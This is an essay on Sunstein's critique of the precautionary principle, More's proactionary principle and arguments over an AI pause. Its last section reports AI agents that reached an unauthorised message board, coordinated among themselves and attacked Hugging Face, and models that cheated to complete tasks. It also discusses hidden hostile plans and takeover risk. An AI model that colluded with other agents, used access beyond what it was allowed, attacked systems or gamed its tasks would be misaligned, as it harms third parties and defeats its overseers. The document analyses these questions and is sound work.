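# Sunstein's Laws of Fear, the proactionary principle and the argument over precaution on AI

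## Sunstein's argument that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for regulating risk, all based on the idea that a lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to delay protection against it. The principle began in environmental law, and people now invoke it in debates about medicines, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known critic is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle is incoherent because it forbids the steps it requires. Max More's proactionary principle, from 2004, goes further and makes freedom to innovate the default. Opponents of a pause in AI development have since used both arguments.

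The demand for precaution arose from regulatory failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Precautionary Principles*, governments often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had yet proved the causal link, and by the time science had tied asbestos to lung disease it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, writes that the precautionary principle first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. The European Commission formally adopted it in 2000. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counted at least twenty mutually incompatible definitions of it.

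The usual example of the weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The usual example of the strong version is a statement from a 1998 meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the burden of proof should lie with whoever proposes the activity, not with the public. The Wingspread statement requires action, while Principle 15 only rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. It also drops Rio's conditions that the harm be serious or irreversible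 and the measures cost-effective.

How demanding the Wingspread statement is depends on what the proponent has to prove. Clarke points out that it is a weak version of the precautionary principle if the proponent only has to show that the likely benefits exceed the likely costs, and a strong version if the proponent has to show that there is no risk at all of serious harm.

Sunstein accepts the weak version. He developed his argument in a law review article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), and the book reuses its definition of the strong version. In the article, he calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they will accept any rule. People buy smoke detectors and wear seat belts without being certain of a fire or a crash, and he thinks a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious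 attention.

### The paralysis objection

The strong version, as Sunstein defines it, requires regulation wherever health, safety or the environment might be in danger, however speculative the evidence and however costly the controls. He adds one limit, to keep the definition from being absurd: the risk must have some scientific plausibility. It is not enough that someone, somewhere, takes it seriously. But the threshold is minimal, and once the evidence crosses it there is something like a presumption in favour of stringent controls. (He treats some possible catastrophes separately, in the book and again in a 2024 paper on AI.)

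The simplest complaint about such a rule is that it would be ruinously expensive. Sunstein thinks this is right as far as it goes but misses something. If endless precaution would impoverish everyone, why would the principle not require precaution against that? His own objection, the paralysis objection, starts from there. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The strong version demands stringent controls on any course of action that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, provided the risk meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.
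2. This demand covers whatever a government might do about a hazard, including regulating it and leaving it alone.
3. Leaving the hazard alone carries a risk that meets the threshold.
4. Regulating it also carries risks that meet the threshold. Regulation can take away benefits, it can bring substitute risks (hazards that a measure against one danger creates or makes worse), and it uses up money, which may itself cost lives.
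5. Half-measures carry some of both.
6. So the strong version forbids every option, and gives no guidance at all.

The argument is logically valid and depends mainly on two of its steps. The first is that the rule applies to regulation as well as to the thing regulated. Clarke, who accepts the paradox, observes that people normally apply the principle to one proposed activity at a time and do not compare alternatives. They run into no contradiction until they apply the rule to the resulting ban. The second is that the risks of regulating will nearly always meet the rule's threshold, which is plausible mainly because Sunstein has set the threshold so low.

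Some economists think that expensive regulation kills people by making them poorer, and Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent. He does not endorse either figure, and he notes that others find the whole effect unlikely. But the strong version has such a low threshold for requiring precautions that it is enough for reasonable people to believe in the effect.

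### Nuclear power and arsenic

Nuclear power is the easiest of Sunstein's cases to follow. A reactor might cause a catastrophe, and nobody can show that the chance is close to zero, so the strong version seems to require a ban. But a country without reactors may well burn more coal, which contributes to global warming and air pollution. The ban therefore creates a risk at least as plausible as the one it removes, so the principle rules out the ban too. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that one could sensibly oppose both energy sources and call for solar power instead, but he answers that such alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. That answer is a claim about the energy market of 2003. If a safe alternative is available at an affordable price, nuclear power is no longer an example of paralysis.

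The arsenic case has better numbers. The United States allowed 50 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, and the Clinton administration proposed to cut the limit to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. This appears to be the kind of situation for which people want a precautionary principle: a known poison, uncertain effects at low doses, and a worst case of more than a hundred deaths a year.

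Removing arsenic can also do harm. Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in a 2001 television interview that the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug private wells with worse water. The expense itself may also lead to deaths. At the two rates Sunstein cites for deaths per dollar of regulatory spending, a $200 million rule would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year, which is more than the lowest estimate of the lives it saves and far fewer than the highest. So a regulator who looks only for possible harms will find them whichever limit she picks.

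The law professor Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, doubts that regulators could work out how many households would switch to wells, how polluted those wells would be, or how much the households' health would suffer. He warns that opponents of a rule can use such a risk as a scare tactic. He is right that an interview is weak evidence. But this does not hurt Sunstein's argument much, because the strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, must apply even when the evidence is weak. The objection succeeds only if the principle requires more than a speculative risk, and its defenders go on to add that requirement.

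### Why the principle seems to work

Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids everything, yet many people think it tells them what to do. He thinks this is because they see only some of the risks in front of them. In *A Concluding Note* (2005), which closes *Laws of Fear*, he writes that human cognition and social influences "make certain hazards stand out from the background". The 2003 article describes five mechanisms, most of them familiar from behavioural economics.

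Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In the classic experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more highly than people who had not. Sunstein argues that in regulation, people see a new hazard as a loss but hardly notice the benefits a ban would take away, because they see those as forgone gains. He thinks this is why the principle seems to give such a clear reason to oppose genetically modified food, even though such food might also feed people more cheaply.

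A closely related belief is that nature is benevolent, so danger comes mostly from human meddling. The public tends to trust natural chemicals more than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85 percent of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are generally less harmful. Sunstein also cites a study that attributes 1,265 annual cancer deaths in England to ionising radiation, only 25 of them from man-made sources.

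The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as the memory fades. The accident at Three Mile Island made a nuclear disaster easy for Americans to picture. France relies heavily on nuclear power but had no comparable accident, and it never developed a strong movement to ban it. People readily see that arsenic is dangerous, but they need several steps of reasoning to see that closing a reactor can mean relying on a coal plant instead.

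People may also ignore likelihood altogether, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to get out of a study in which something bad might happen to them. When the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 for the same chances.

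System neglect, the last of the five, is the failure to see that changing one part of a system will alter the others. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a region simulated on a computer. Many of them, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters, for instance by adding cattle without anticipating the overgrazing. Sunstein also borrows a case from New York, where parents in 1993 demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when it turned out that the work would close the schools for weeks.

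These are good reasons to believe that people make such mistakes, but weaker evidence that the mistakes explain the appeal of the precautionary principle, since nobody in the experiments was applying it. Sunstein infers that connection, and mostly presents it as an inference. Not all biases push towards too much caution. Sunstein mentions short-sightedness, unrealistic optimism and the wish to avoid anxiety, which all lead people to ignore real dangers, and he grants that the principle can do some practical good by correcting for them. He answers that the neglected interests are often on both sides. Environmentalists can worry about both reactors and coal, and the people who would gain from a new crop or drug are easy to overlook too.

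### Do the replies defeat it?

The psychological half of the argument is easier to attack. In *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, Clarke (2010) uses Sunstein's own claims about bias against him. If bias keeps us from noticing some outcomes, and therefore from noticing that the principle forbids everything, then biased people can apply the principle without paralysis. And if bias is that pervasive, it must also distort cost-benefit analysis, the method Sunstein prefers, which compares options by adding up their expected gains and losses. To justify switching to cost-benefit analysis, Sunstein would have to show that biased people get worse results in practice from the precautionary principle, and Clarke finds that the book doesn't show this.

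This seems correct, but it does not make the strong principle coherent. If a rule gives definite answers only because its users overlook half the risks, its answers depend on which risks they happen to notice, and that does not count in its favour. Clarke's objection does weaken Sunstein's further step from "the strong version is incoherent" to "use cost-benefit analysis instead". Clarke thinks a slower argument for that step, drawing on evidence about how far people can reduce their biases, would have good prospects. The New York parents provide a little such evidence, since they judged differently once the drawbacks were in plain sight. Mandel and Gathii's (2006) review of the book, *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, similarly finds that the critique of the principle has merit but that Sunstein's own proposals are deficient.

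In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel (2015) challenges the logical half of Sunstein's argument. He is also unusually critical of the principle's other defenders. Some propose applying the principle only above a fixed level of evidence. Steel replies that evidence for a precaution's harmful side effects can also reach that level, and then the contradiction returns. Others say that each application of the principle concerns one salient danger and may ignore the rest, which he thinks confirms Sunstein's diagnosis. He also rejects the defense that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, because regulation is itself a government action and can cause harm.

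Steel's solution is a two-part test of proportionality. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass. For Steel, a "version" is a rule that specifies a level of evidence, a kind of harm and a remedy, all of which can vary from case to case.

The version "if an activity might lead to irreversible harm, ban it" recommends a ban on nuclear reactors. But if the ban means more coal, and coal might irreversibly warm the planet, the same version also recommends against the ban. The ban therefore fails the consistency test, and this version cannot justify it. A version that requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then a feasible alternative, would no longer forbid everything. It might well recommend replacing reactors with a power source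 against which there is no such evidence. Tighter safety rules, with few side effects, could also pass the test.

Steel's test accepts Sunstein's contradiction and rejects every version of the precautionary principle that leads to it, usually including the one Sunstein attacked. Where the hazard and all the serious remedies carry well-evidenced dangers, the test may reject every version. A regulator would then have no guidance, which is no better than contradictory guidance. The versions that survive still differ from cost-benefit analysis. They use efficiency to rank the precautions that have already passed, but don't require a precaution's expected gains to exceed its costs, so they can recommend one when nobody can estimate the gains.

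Sachs thinks Sunstein criticizes the wrong version of the strong precautionary principle. Sachs defines it as saying that regulation should presumptively apply when an activity poses *serious* threats, even under scientific uncertainty, and that the activity's proponent carries the burden of overcoming that presumption. A company can meet this burden by showing that the risk is acceptable under a standard set by the legislature, which can even be a cost-benefit test, so it doesn't have to prove zero risk. Sachs calls Sunstein's definition a caricature built on two obscure statements, and he quotes an admission from *Laws of Fear* that the strongest versions may reflect "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

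The charge is about half fair, because Sunstein did not invent the loose version of the principle, but better versions were available. In 2003 he said his definition matched what many of the principle's most enthusiastic proponents believed, and the Wingspread Statement called for precaution in "all human endeavors". Sachs himself declines to adopt the Wingspread wording because it does not require the threat to be serious.

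Sachs's stronger evidence is that American law already works this way in some areas. The Food and Drug Administration keeps every new drug off the market until its manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective. Sunstein uses drug approval as an example of paralysis, because delays also lead to deaths. Sachs answers that the United States has kept this system for decades alongside a highly innovative drug industry, and that the agency has set up faster tracks for urgent medicines. Medical licensing has the same structure. All fifty states require doctors to have a licence, although this limits the supply of doctors and 65 million people in the country live in areas short of health professionals. The treaty that banned the pesticide DDT lets countries opt out to control malarial mosquitoes.

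None of these institutions is paralysed. But legislators, not the principle, determined that unlicensed surgeons are a worse danger than too few surgeons. They weighed one risk against the other and assigned the burden of proof accordingly. Sachs more or less accepts this. He describes the principle as a framework whose details come from legislation. He would not apply it to natural disasters, which have no proponent who could carry the burden, or to risks that courts and insurers already handle tolerably well, for which review in advance is too costly.

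Given these replies, the paralysis objection holds against a rule that demands stringent control of every possible harm on minimal evidence, whatever the option, but not against a rule with a consistency test or a presumption that evidence can rebut. Sunstein allowed in 2003 that the principle could be amended to remove the problem, and said that it would then be much less distinctive and would come to resemble an ordinary weighing of benefits and costs.

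Sachs has an answer to that last point, because weighing costs and benefits requires evidence. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the EPA had to prove "unreasonable risk", with extensive cost-benefit balancing, before it could restrict a chemical already on sale. By Sachs's count, it had done so for five chemicals in thirty-five years. Under the European Union's chemicals law, a manufacturer may not sell more than a small volume of a chemical without supplying safety data. Two such regimes could use the same cost-benefit test and still treat the same untested chemical in opposite ways, because they differ on who loses when there is too little evidence. The paralysis objection does not show which default is better, so a critic who wants the American one needs a separate argument for it.

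## The proactionary principle of More, and of Fuller and Lipinska

Max More offers the argument for a permissive default that Sunstein's critique lacks. More is a philosopher and an early leader of transhumanism, a movement to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology. His proactionary principle requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction, taking into account what would be lost because of it.

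The principle came out of the 2004 Vital Progress Summit, run by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that More co-founded. Natasha Vita-More chaired the summit, and the keynote speakers included Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey. More wrote in the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* that the participants thought the precautionary principle was strongly biased against technological progress, although humanity would need new technology to feed billions more people and to fight disease and ageing.

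That draft had seven parts. The July 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), had ten, although its introduction gives the number as nine. Under the new parts, decision-makers should hear everyone affected, keep their methods simple, and arrange for a later review. In November, More (2005) merged two of the parts into a single list of priorities in an "almost-final" version of *The Proactionary Principle*, and added a rule about respecting the different trade-offs people make. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* added that restrictions should be as narrow as they can be while still working. More's chapter in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) has only five parts and adds that those responsible for harm should make restitution swiftly, but it leaves the burden of proof where all his earlier versions had put it. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* also cut the ten parts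 to five, in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, and argued for moving harmful technologies to better uses instead of banning them.

### What the parts require

Six of the ten parts matter most, and only one of them, freedom to innovate, assigns the burden of proof outright. More writes that this freedom is valuable to humanity and that the burden "therefore" belongs to those who propose restrictions. This doesn't follow without further argument, because health is valuable too, and the same reasoning would require innovators to prove their products harmless.

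More has better arguments elsewhere. Under the common law, people are liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More thinks a precautionary ban bypasses this system and works like an injunction that no court has granted. He also argues that people learn what a technology does partly by using it, so a ban prolongs the uncertainty its supporters use to justify it. In 2013 he claimed that applying precaution literally would have stopped airplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. The argument from learning seems the best of these, but it works only when people can survive and correct early mistakes.

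Objectivity, the second part, requires explicit forecasts based on available science, with disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and outside review. This requirement applies equally to both sides and does not itself assign the burden of proof. But there is often little science on new hazards, and under More's default, the person asking for a restriction loses when there is little evidence.

Triage gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones, because money and attention are limited. In effect, anyone who warns of a new danger must provide evidence before it can compete with established threats for resources.

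Symmetrical treatment means judging technological risks on the same basis as natural risks. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones. This part of the principle favours neither side, and it removes a special suspicion of artificial things that Sunstein also criticises. However, it does not treat innovation and restriction symmetrically, since More still wants only restriction to need a justification.

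The most demanding part is proportionality. Regulators may consider restrictions only if the potential impact has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also has benefits, they must then discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it, and keep any restriction in proportion to what remains. The advocate of a restriction has to prove all of this: the probability, the severity and that the restriction is proportionate. On an ordinary reading of "significant probability", Sunstein's one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would fail More's test on probability alone, regardless of the expected number of deaths.

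Under "renew and refresh", More proposes a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a decision once conditions may have changed. He doesn't say who has the burden of proof at the review. If it stays with the advocates of restriction, they have to defend each ban again. But the review also applies to permissions, so regulators get a chance to catch mistakes that the permissive default let through.

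### How More differs from Sunstein

More and Sunstein make many of the same complaints about precaution. Both say that its supporters overlook the harm regulation does. In 2013 More gave a short version of the paralysis objection, arguing that the precautionary principle is itself dangerous and therefore requires precautions against its own use.

They draw different conclusions from this. Sunstein wants to compare costs and benefits without presuming in favour of either side. More rejects all versions of the precautionary principle as inadequate, including the weak one that Sunstein accepts, and adopts the opposite default. In practice he is closer to the weak version than this suggests, because he agrees that regulators may act without full scientific certainty. When the evidence is good, he would often reach the same decision as Sunstein, because he says to count the costs of restrictions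 as fully as other effects. When there is too little evidence to compare costs and benefits, More would let the technology go ahead. The paralysis objection does not support this rule. It does not refute it either, because a default that only permits things cannot forbid every option, but the rule could be consistent and still be bad.

In *Knowledge kills action*, Holbrook and Briggle argue that More exaggerates the contrast with precaution by attacking a caricature of it. Both principles require some knowledge of the risks before anyone acts, but they differ over how much, at what stage and at whose expense. Their example is hydraulic fracturing, which injects fluid at high pressure to release oil and gas. When they wrote, Texas and Pennsylvania were letting companies drill and dealing with problems as they arose, while New York had a moratorium until it finished its impact studies. In Briggle,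 Fuller and colleagues' *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (2013), Veronika Lipinska granted that Holbrook and Briggle had made a strong case for similarities in how the two principles assess risk and avoid recklessness. This seems right for most cases, but whether drilling can go ahead before the studies are finished still matters a great deal to people who live near a well.

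### A new hazard that is irreversible and unproven

More's text is hardest to apply to a danger that nobody has demonstrated and nobody could undo. Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that digests plastic. Ecologists can describe how it might ruin soils, but have never observed the effect and can't estimate how likely it is. Once the microbe has spread, nobody can recall it.

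More's priorities conflict here. He ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones, which counts against acting on the warning, but he also ranks irreversible impacts above transient ones, which counts in favour of acting. He never says how to trade one against the other. If his list is a strict order, it counts against acting, because the November 2005 version puts proven threats a step above irreversible ones. But he mentions irreversibility in a clause about choosing the measure with the highest expected value, so perhaps he wants an ordinary calculation in which a large enough permanent loss can outweigh a small probability. The ecologists don't have the probability they would need for that calculation.

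In practice the conflict may never come up. More's list is for choosing among measures, and regulators cannot consider restrictive measures until the hazard passes the test of probability and severity. The ecologists can show severity at most, so under the burden of proof the company may release the microbe. More argues similarly in his 2013 chapter in More and Vita-More's collection, where he writes that greater uncertainty gives less justification for major policy changes, and that claims of irreversibility may be false or may concern changes that are not substantial.

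This verdict is not entirely firm, because More never defines "significant". A regulator who counted any scientifically plausible chance of permanent disaster as significant could use the same text to stop the release. Holbrook and Briggle likewise find that the clause leaves plenty of room for restrictions. More also suggests that limited experiments may be better than universal prohibition. A sealed trial would be the obvious course, but if the company refused to run one, the regulator would first have to justify forcing it to, since that is also a restriction.

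The safeguards that make More's default reasonable in ordinary cases also fail here. A review helps only if people can still correct the mistake, and restitution helps only if the damage is small enough for someone to pay for it. More's answer in 2013 to engineered viruses that might cause human extinction was to develop better ways to detect and defeat them, and to do so faster than others develop the viruses. That is sensible against an enemy who would ignore any ban, but it doesn't justify permitting a release that a regulator could prevent.

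### What Fuller and Lipinska change

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, from its law department, took up the principle in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They expect the dispute between precaution and proaction to replace the one between left and right. Fuller keeps More's burden of proof. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he says that the proactionary principle should govern innovation in general, with precaution as a side constraint that its advocates must justify case by case. He calls this roughly the opposite of European Union law.

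Fuller and Lipinska's reasons differ from More's and are partly religious. They hold that humans differ from other animals in trying to transcend their own nature and become god-like, which requires taking risks. They therefore think a policy of avoiding harm suppresses what is distinctively human. In a sympathetic review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, Scalambrino (2014) quotes their complaint that European policy always worries about who will be harmed before who will benefit. They think this is humane only if the worst thing that can happen to you is disruption to your usual way of being.

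They also speak of both a right and a duty to take part in science. Fuller argues that laboratory experiments, simulations and clinical trials cannot replace what people learn from trying an innovation in the real world. If so, progress needs many participants, and too few people may take part if the choice is left to them.

Fuller's proposal gives the state a bigger role. Holbrook and Briggle describe it as a reformed welfare state that rewards citizens for taking risks and protects them from the consequences, so that corporations do not direct the whole enterprise for profit. Fuller and Lipinska also propose "hedgenetics", a scheme in which groups would collectively own the genes they share and could benefit when researchers use them. They accept the word eugenics for their programme, but reject both the old authoritarian kind and a free market in designer babies.

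More would give individuals information and warnings about a risky product and let them make their own trade-offs. If the product causes harm, the producer pays, or the user does if the user is responsible. Under his approach nobody has a duty to take part in science, whereas under Fuller and Lipinska's scheme citizens might have one, and the public would share the cost when experiments go wrong.

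### Who would bear the harm

Raven (2015), in *Who wants to live forever?*, complains that More's principle leaves someone else to clean up. The complaint is a little unfair, because More wrote about compensation and remediation from the start and later asked for swift restitution. But restitution depends on tracing the harm to a producer who can afford to pay, and More does not explain what happens when there is no such producer.

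Critics have pressed the same point harder against Fuller and Lipinska, whose wording leaves them more open to it. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in a review excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, quotes them as saying that their programme will need "mass surveillance and experimentation" and that many people may turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science". Elliott sees little sign that they know how this might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. The present rules on medical research exist because researchers abused such groups. He mentions the Tuskegee experiment, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and asks who is to take the risks and under what circumstances.

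The journal *Sociology* published a symposium on the book, with reviews by Michael Hauskeller (2015), in *Book Review Symposium*, and by Matthew David and Dora Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*. David and Meredith worry mainly about unequal information. Fuller and Lipinska would let everyone steer research by investing their money or their biology, but people differ greatly in how much they know about the risks. David and Meredith also doubt that a collective version of a hedge fund would keep genes out of corporate hands. But they credit Fuller and Lipinska with seeing that markets and laboratories won't ensure fair access by themselves, and with trying to work out what justice would then require.

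Other critics ask whether the sacrifices would pay off. The blog review *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat* argues that if weak rules on human experiments produced fast medical progress, the Soviet Union should have been among the most medically advanced countries. It adds that the book hardly discusses protections for children. In *Social Epistemology Transformed*, a critique of Fuller's next book, Lynch (2016) predicts that many people would suffer ill health so that a select few could be enhanced.

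Fuller comes closest to an answer in his interview with the Breakthrough Institute. He admits that people are bound to be harmed and says proactionaries should get clearer about what would count as adequate compensation. He also discusses an experiment in which Facebook manipulated the emotions of 700,000 users through their news feeds. He thinks the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guesses that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had explicitly told them they could use the results.

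This meets part of the objection, since openness and a share in the results are better than secret experiments for someone else's profit. But Facebook's users risked little more than a bad mood, while Elliott is worried about experiments that could kill people, who could not then be compensated. Openness protects people mainly by letting them refuse once they know the risks, and a duty to take part would weaken that protection. More's version at least lets people refuse a technology for themselves, although it cannot protect them from a hazard that spreads to everyone.

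## How opponents of an AI pause use these arguments

An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of AI systems beyond a set level of capability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,000 people had signed it by the time the magazine Skeptic wrote about it. Some demands made in 2026 go much further. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the American senator wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic,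 called in September for AI firms to slow down.

Opponents argue that a pause would create dangers of its own, that anyone who wants to restrict AI has to prove the case for it, and that people would die because of the delay. Max More explicitly relies on his proactionary principle. Most of the other writers cite neither him nor Sunstein, though they often reason like one or the other.

### A pause would bring its own dangers

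The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would hold back research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In her view, researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Her evidence is the period before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks this work achieved very little, and says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a leading group, has admitted it. But a pause now would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4 to study.

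Belrose also thought that alignment was going well. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to improve its score in training, acts on everything inside the network, and she expected it to remove secret hostile plans because they don't help the score. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 count against this. Tech Times UK reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents got onto an unauthorised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, and that around 700 then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly cheated to accomplish tasks. Training removes a bad habit only if the habit lowers the score, and cheating can raise it. Still, the incident supports Belrose's point about testing, since researchers with only weaker models would probably not have seen hundreds of agents organise themselves like this.

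Belrose argues that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability, because most proposals would stop the training of stronger models but not chip research. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the extra power immediately, and nobody would have time to test each new system before the next. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. However, a shorter pause would produce a smaller jump, and the six months that the 2023 letter asked for would add only about 15 percent at the same doubling rate. The real figure might be higher if companies stockpiled chips during the halt, but the argument applies mainly to long pauses that end abruptly.

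Belrose also doubts that every country able to build powerful AI would sign a treaty. She expects the least careful researchers to join labs in countries that hadn't signed, perhaps working remotely, and illegal labs in the pausing countries to use computers abroad. She would oppose even a successful worldwide pause, because she thinks the global authority enforcing it could become a permanent tyranny. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, raised a similar fear on a panel in November 2026, after Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had called for a pause. Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

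In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

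These are all substitute risks in Sunstein's sense, like the extra coal use that follows a reactor ban in his example, although neither Belrose nor Bostrom cites him. The argument goes further than the paralysis objection, because a strong precautionary principle that forbids both pausing and continuing gives no reason to continue. Opponents of a pause have to claim that pausing is the more dangerous of the two, and this depends on estimates. Belrose has put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at one or two percent, and the chance that a working global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent. On those figures, a global pause is clearly the worse choice. Someone who put the risk of misalignment at 20 percent and tyranny at 5 percent could agree with her about how pauses go wrong and still want one, provided it removed most of the risk from AI.

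Belrose's estimate for tyranny seems high. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades through treaties and inspections, without a world government. Bostrom describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. Belrose expects enforcement to get harder as hardware becomes smaller and cheaper, so inspections would work better for a two-year pause than a thirty-year one.

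Other critics object mainly to the timing. Sanders had quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the July incident in support of a pause. Patel replied that pausing right now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to make sure that the systems about to take over AI research are well monitored, and well enough aligned to align their successors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says the bill goes too far because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He signed the 2023 letter and still thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years.

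### Who has to prove the case

Belrose begins her post by saying that, since governments don't pause most new technologies, those who want a moratorium must show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its costs. This burden of proof is essentially More's default. It is stricter than cost-benefit analysis because it rules out a pause whose benefits only slightly exceed its costs, and also one whose effects nobody can estimate.

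A commenter on Belrose's post answered that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so the usual default doesn't apply to one that might. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, invoke the precautionary principle to put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show that their AI products are safe. The commenter's reply seems right, if limited. How governments treat most technologies is weak evidence when the dispute is over whether AI is like most technologies, and governments already require proof of safety in advance for new drugs.

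More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He repeated his complaint that precautionary regulation stops people from learning by trial and error. To argue that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, he borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The AI would have to be truly intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, morally alien, self-improving and deceptive. If a catastrophe requires all eight, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The product is 0.4 percent if each probability is 50 percent, and 43 percent if each is 90 percent.

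The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that there are many routes to catastrophe, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AI systems, so their probabilities add up. Four independent routes at 5 percent each, for example, give about 19 percent in total. In a comment, More conceded much of this. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had meant to address only the specific scenario of AI doom, and that Wood's method made sense for the full range of risks. Both calculations can be correct, but multiplying works only if every condition on the list is necessary, and some don't look necessary. For example, an AI need not be unique to do damage, since hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together.

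Wood's other main complaint is that More offers a false choice between stopping advanced AI out of fear and rushing to get its benefits. He compares AI to a fertile valley across a dangerous river, and says sensible travellers would look for a good place to build a bridge. He thinks regulators should let people learn from failures that stay local but be much stricter where a failure could ruin everyone.

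More denied that he had offered only two options. He pointed out that his essay recommends holding the creators and users of AI liable for harm, with product recalls and insurance, and that these measures would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wrote that his presumption in favour of innovation doesn't mean nobody should be cautious. He mainly opposes a central department for AI, because he expects that industry would capture it or that its own incentives would make it obstructive, and he gives American nuclear regulation as an example.

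Max More is right that this is not a case for building AI as fast as possible. But neither liability nor restitution helps after a failure that ruins everyone.

More's 2025 essays give a reason to think such failures are unlikely. In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, he argues that economic, social and psychological obstacles will slow the arrival of superintelligence, so that people will experience a surge of progress rather than an explosion. In the sequel, he asks whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. His default depends on avoiding such an explosion, because it assumes that people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. Belrose likewise expects slow progress unless a pause disrupts it. If AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, a premise that both of their arguments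 need will be false.

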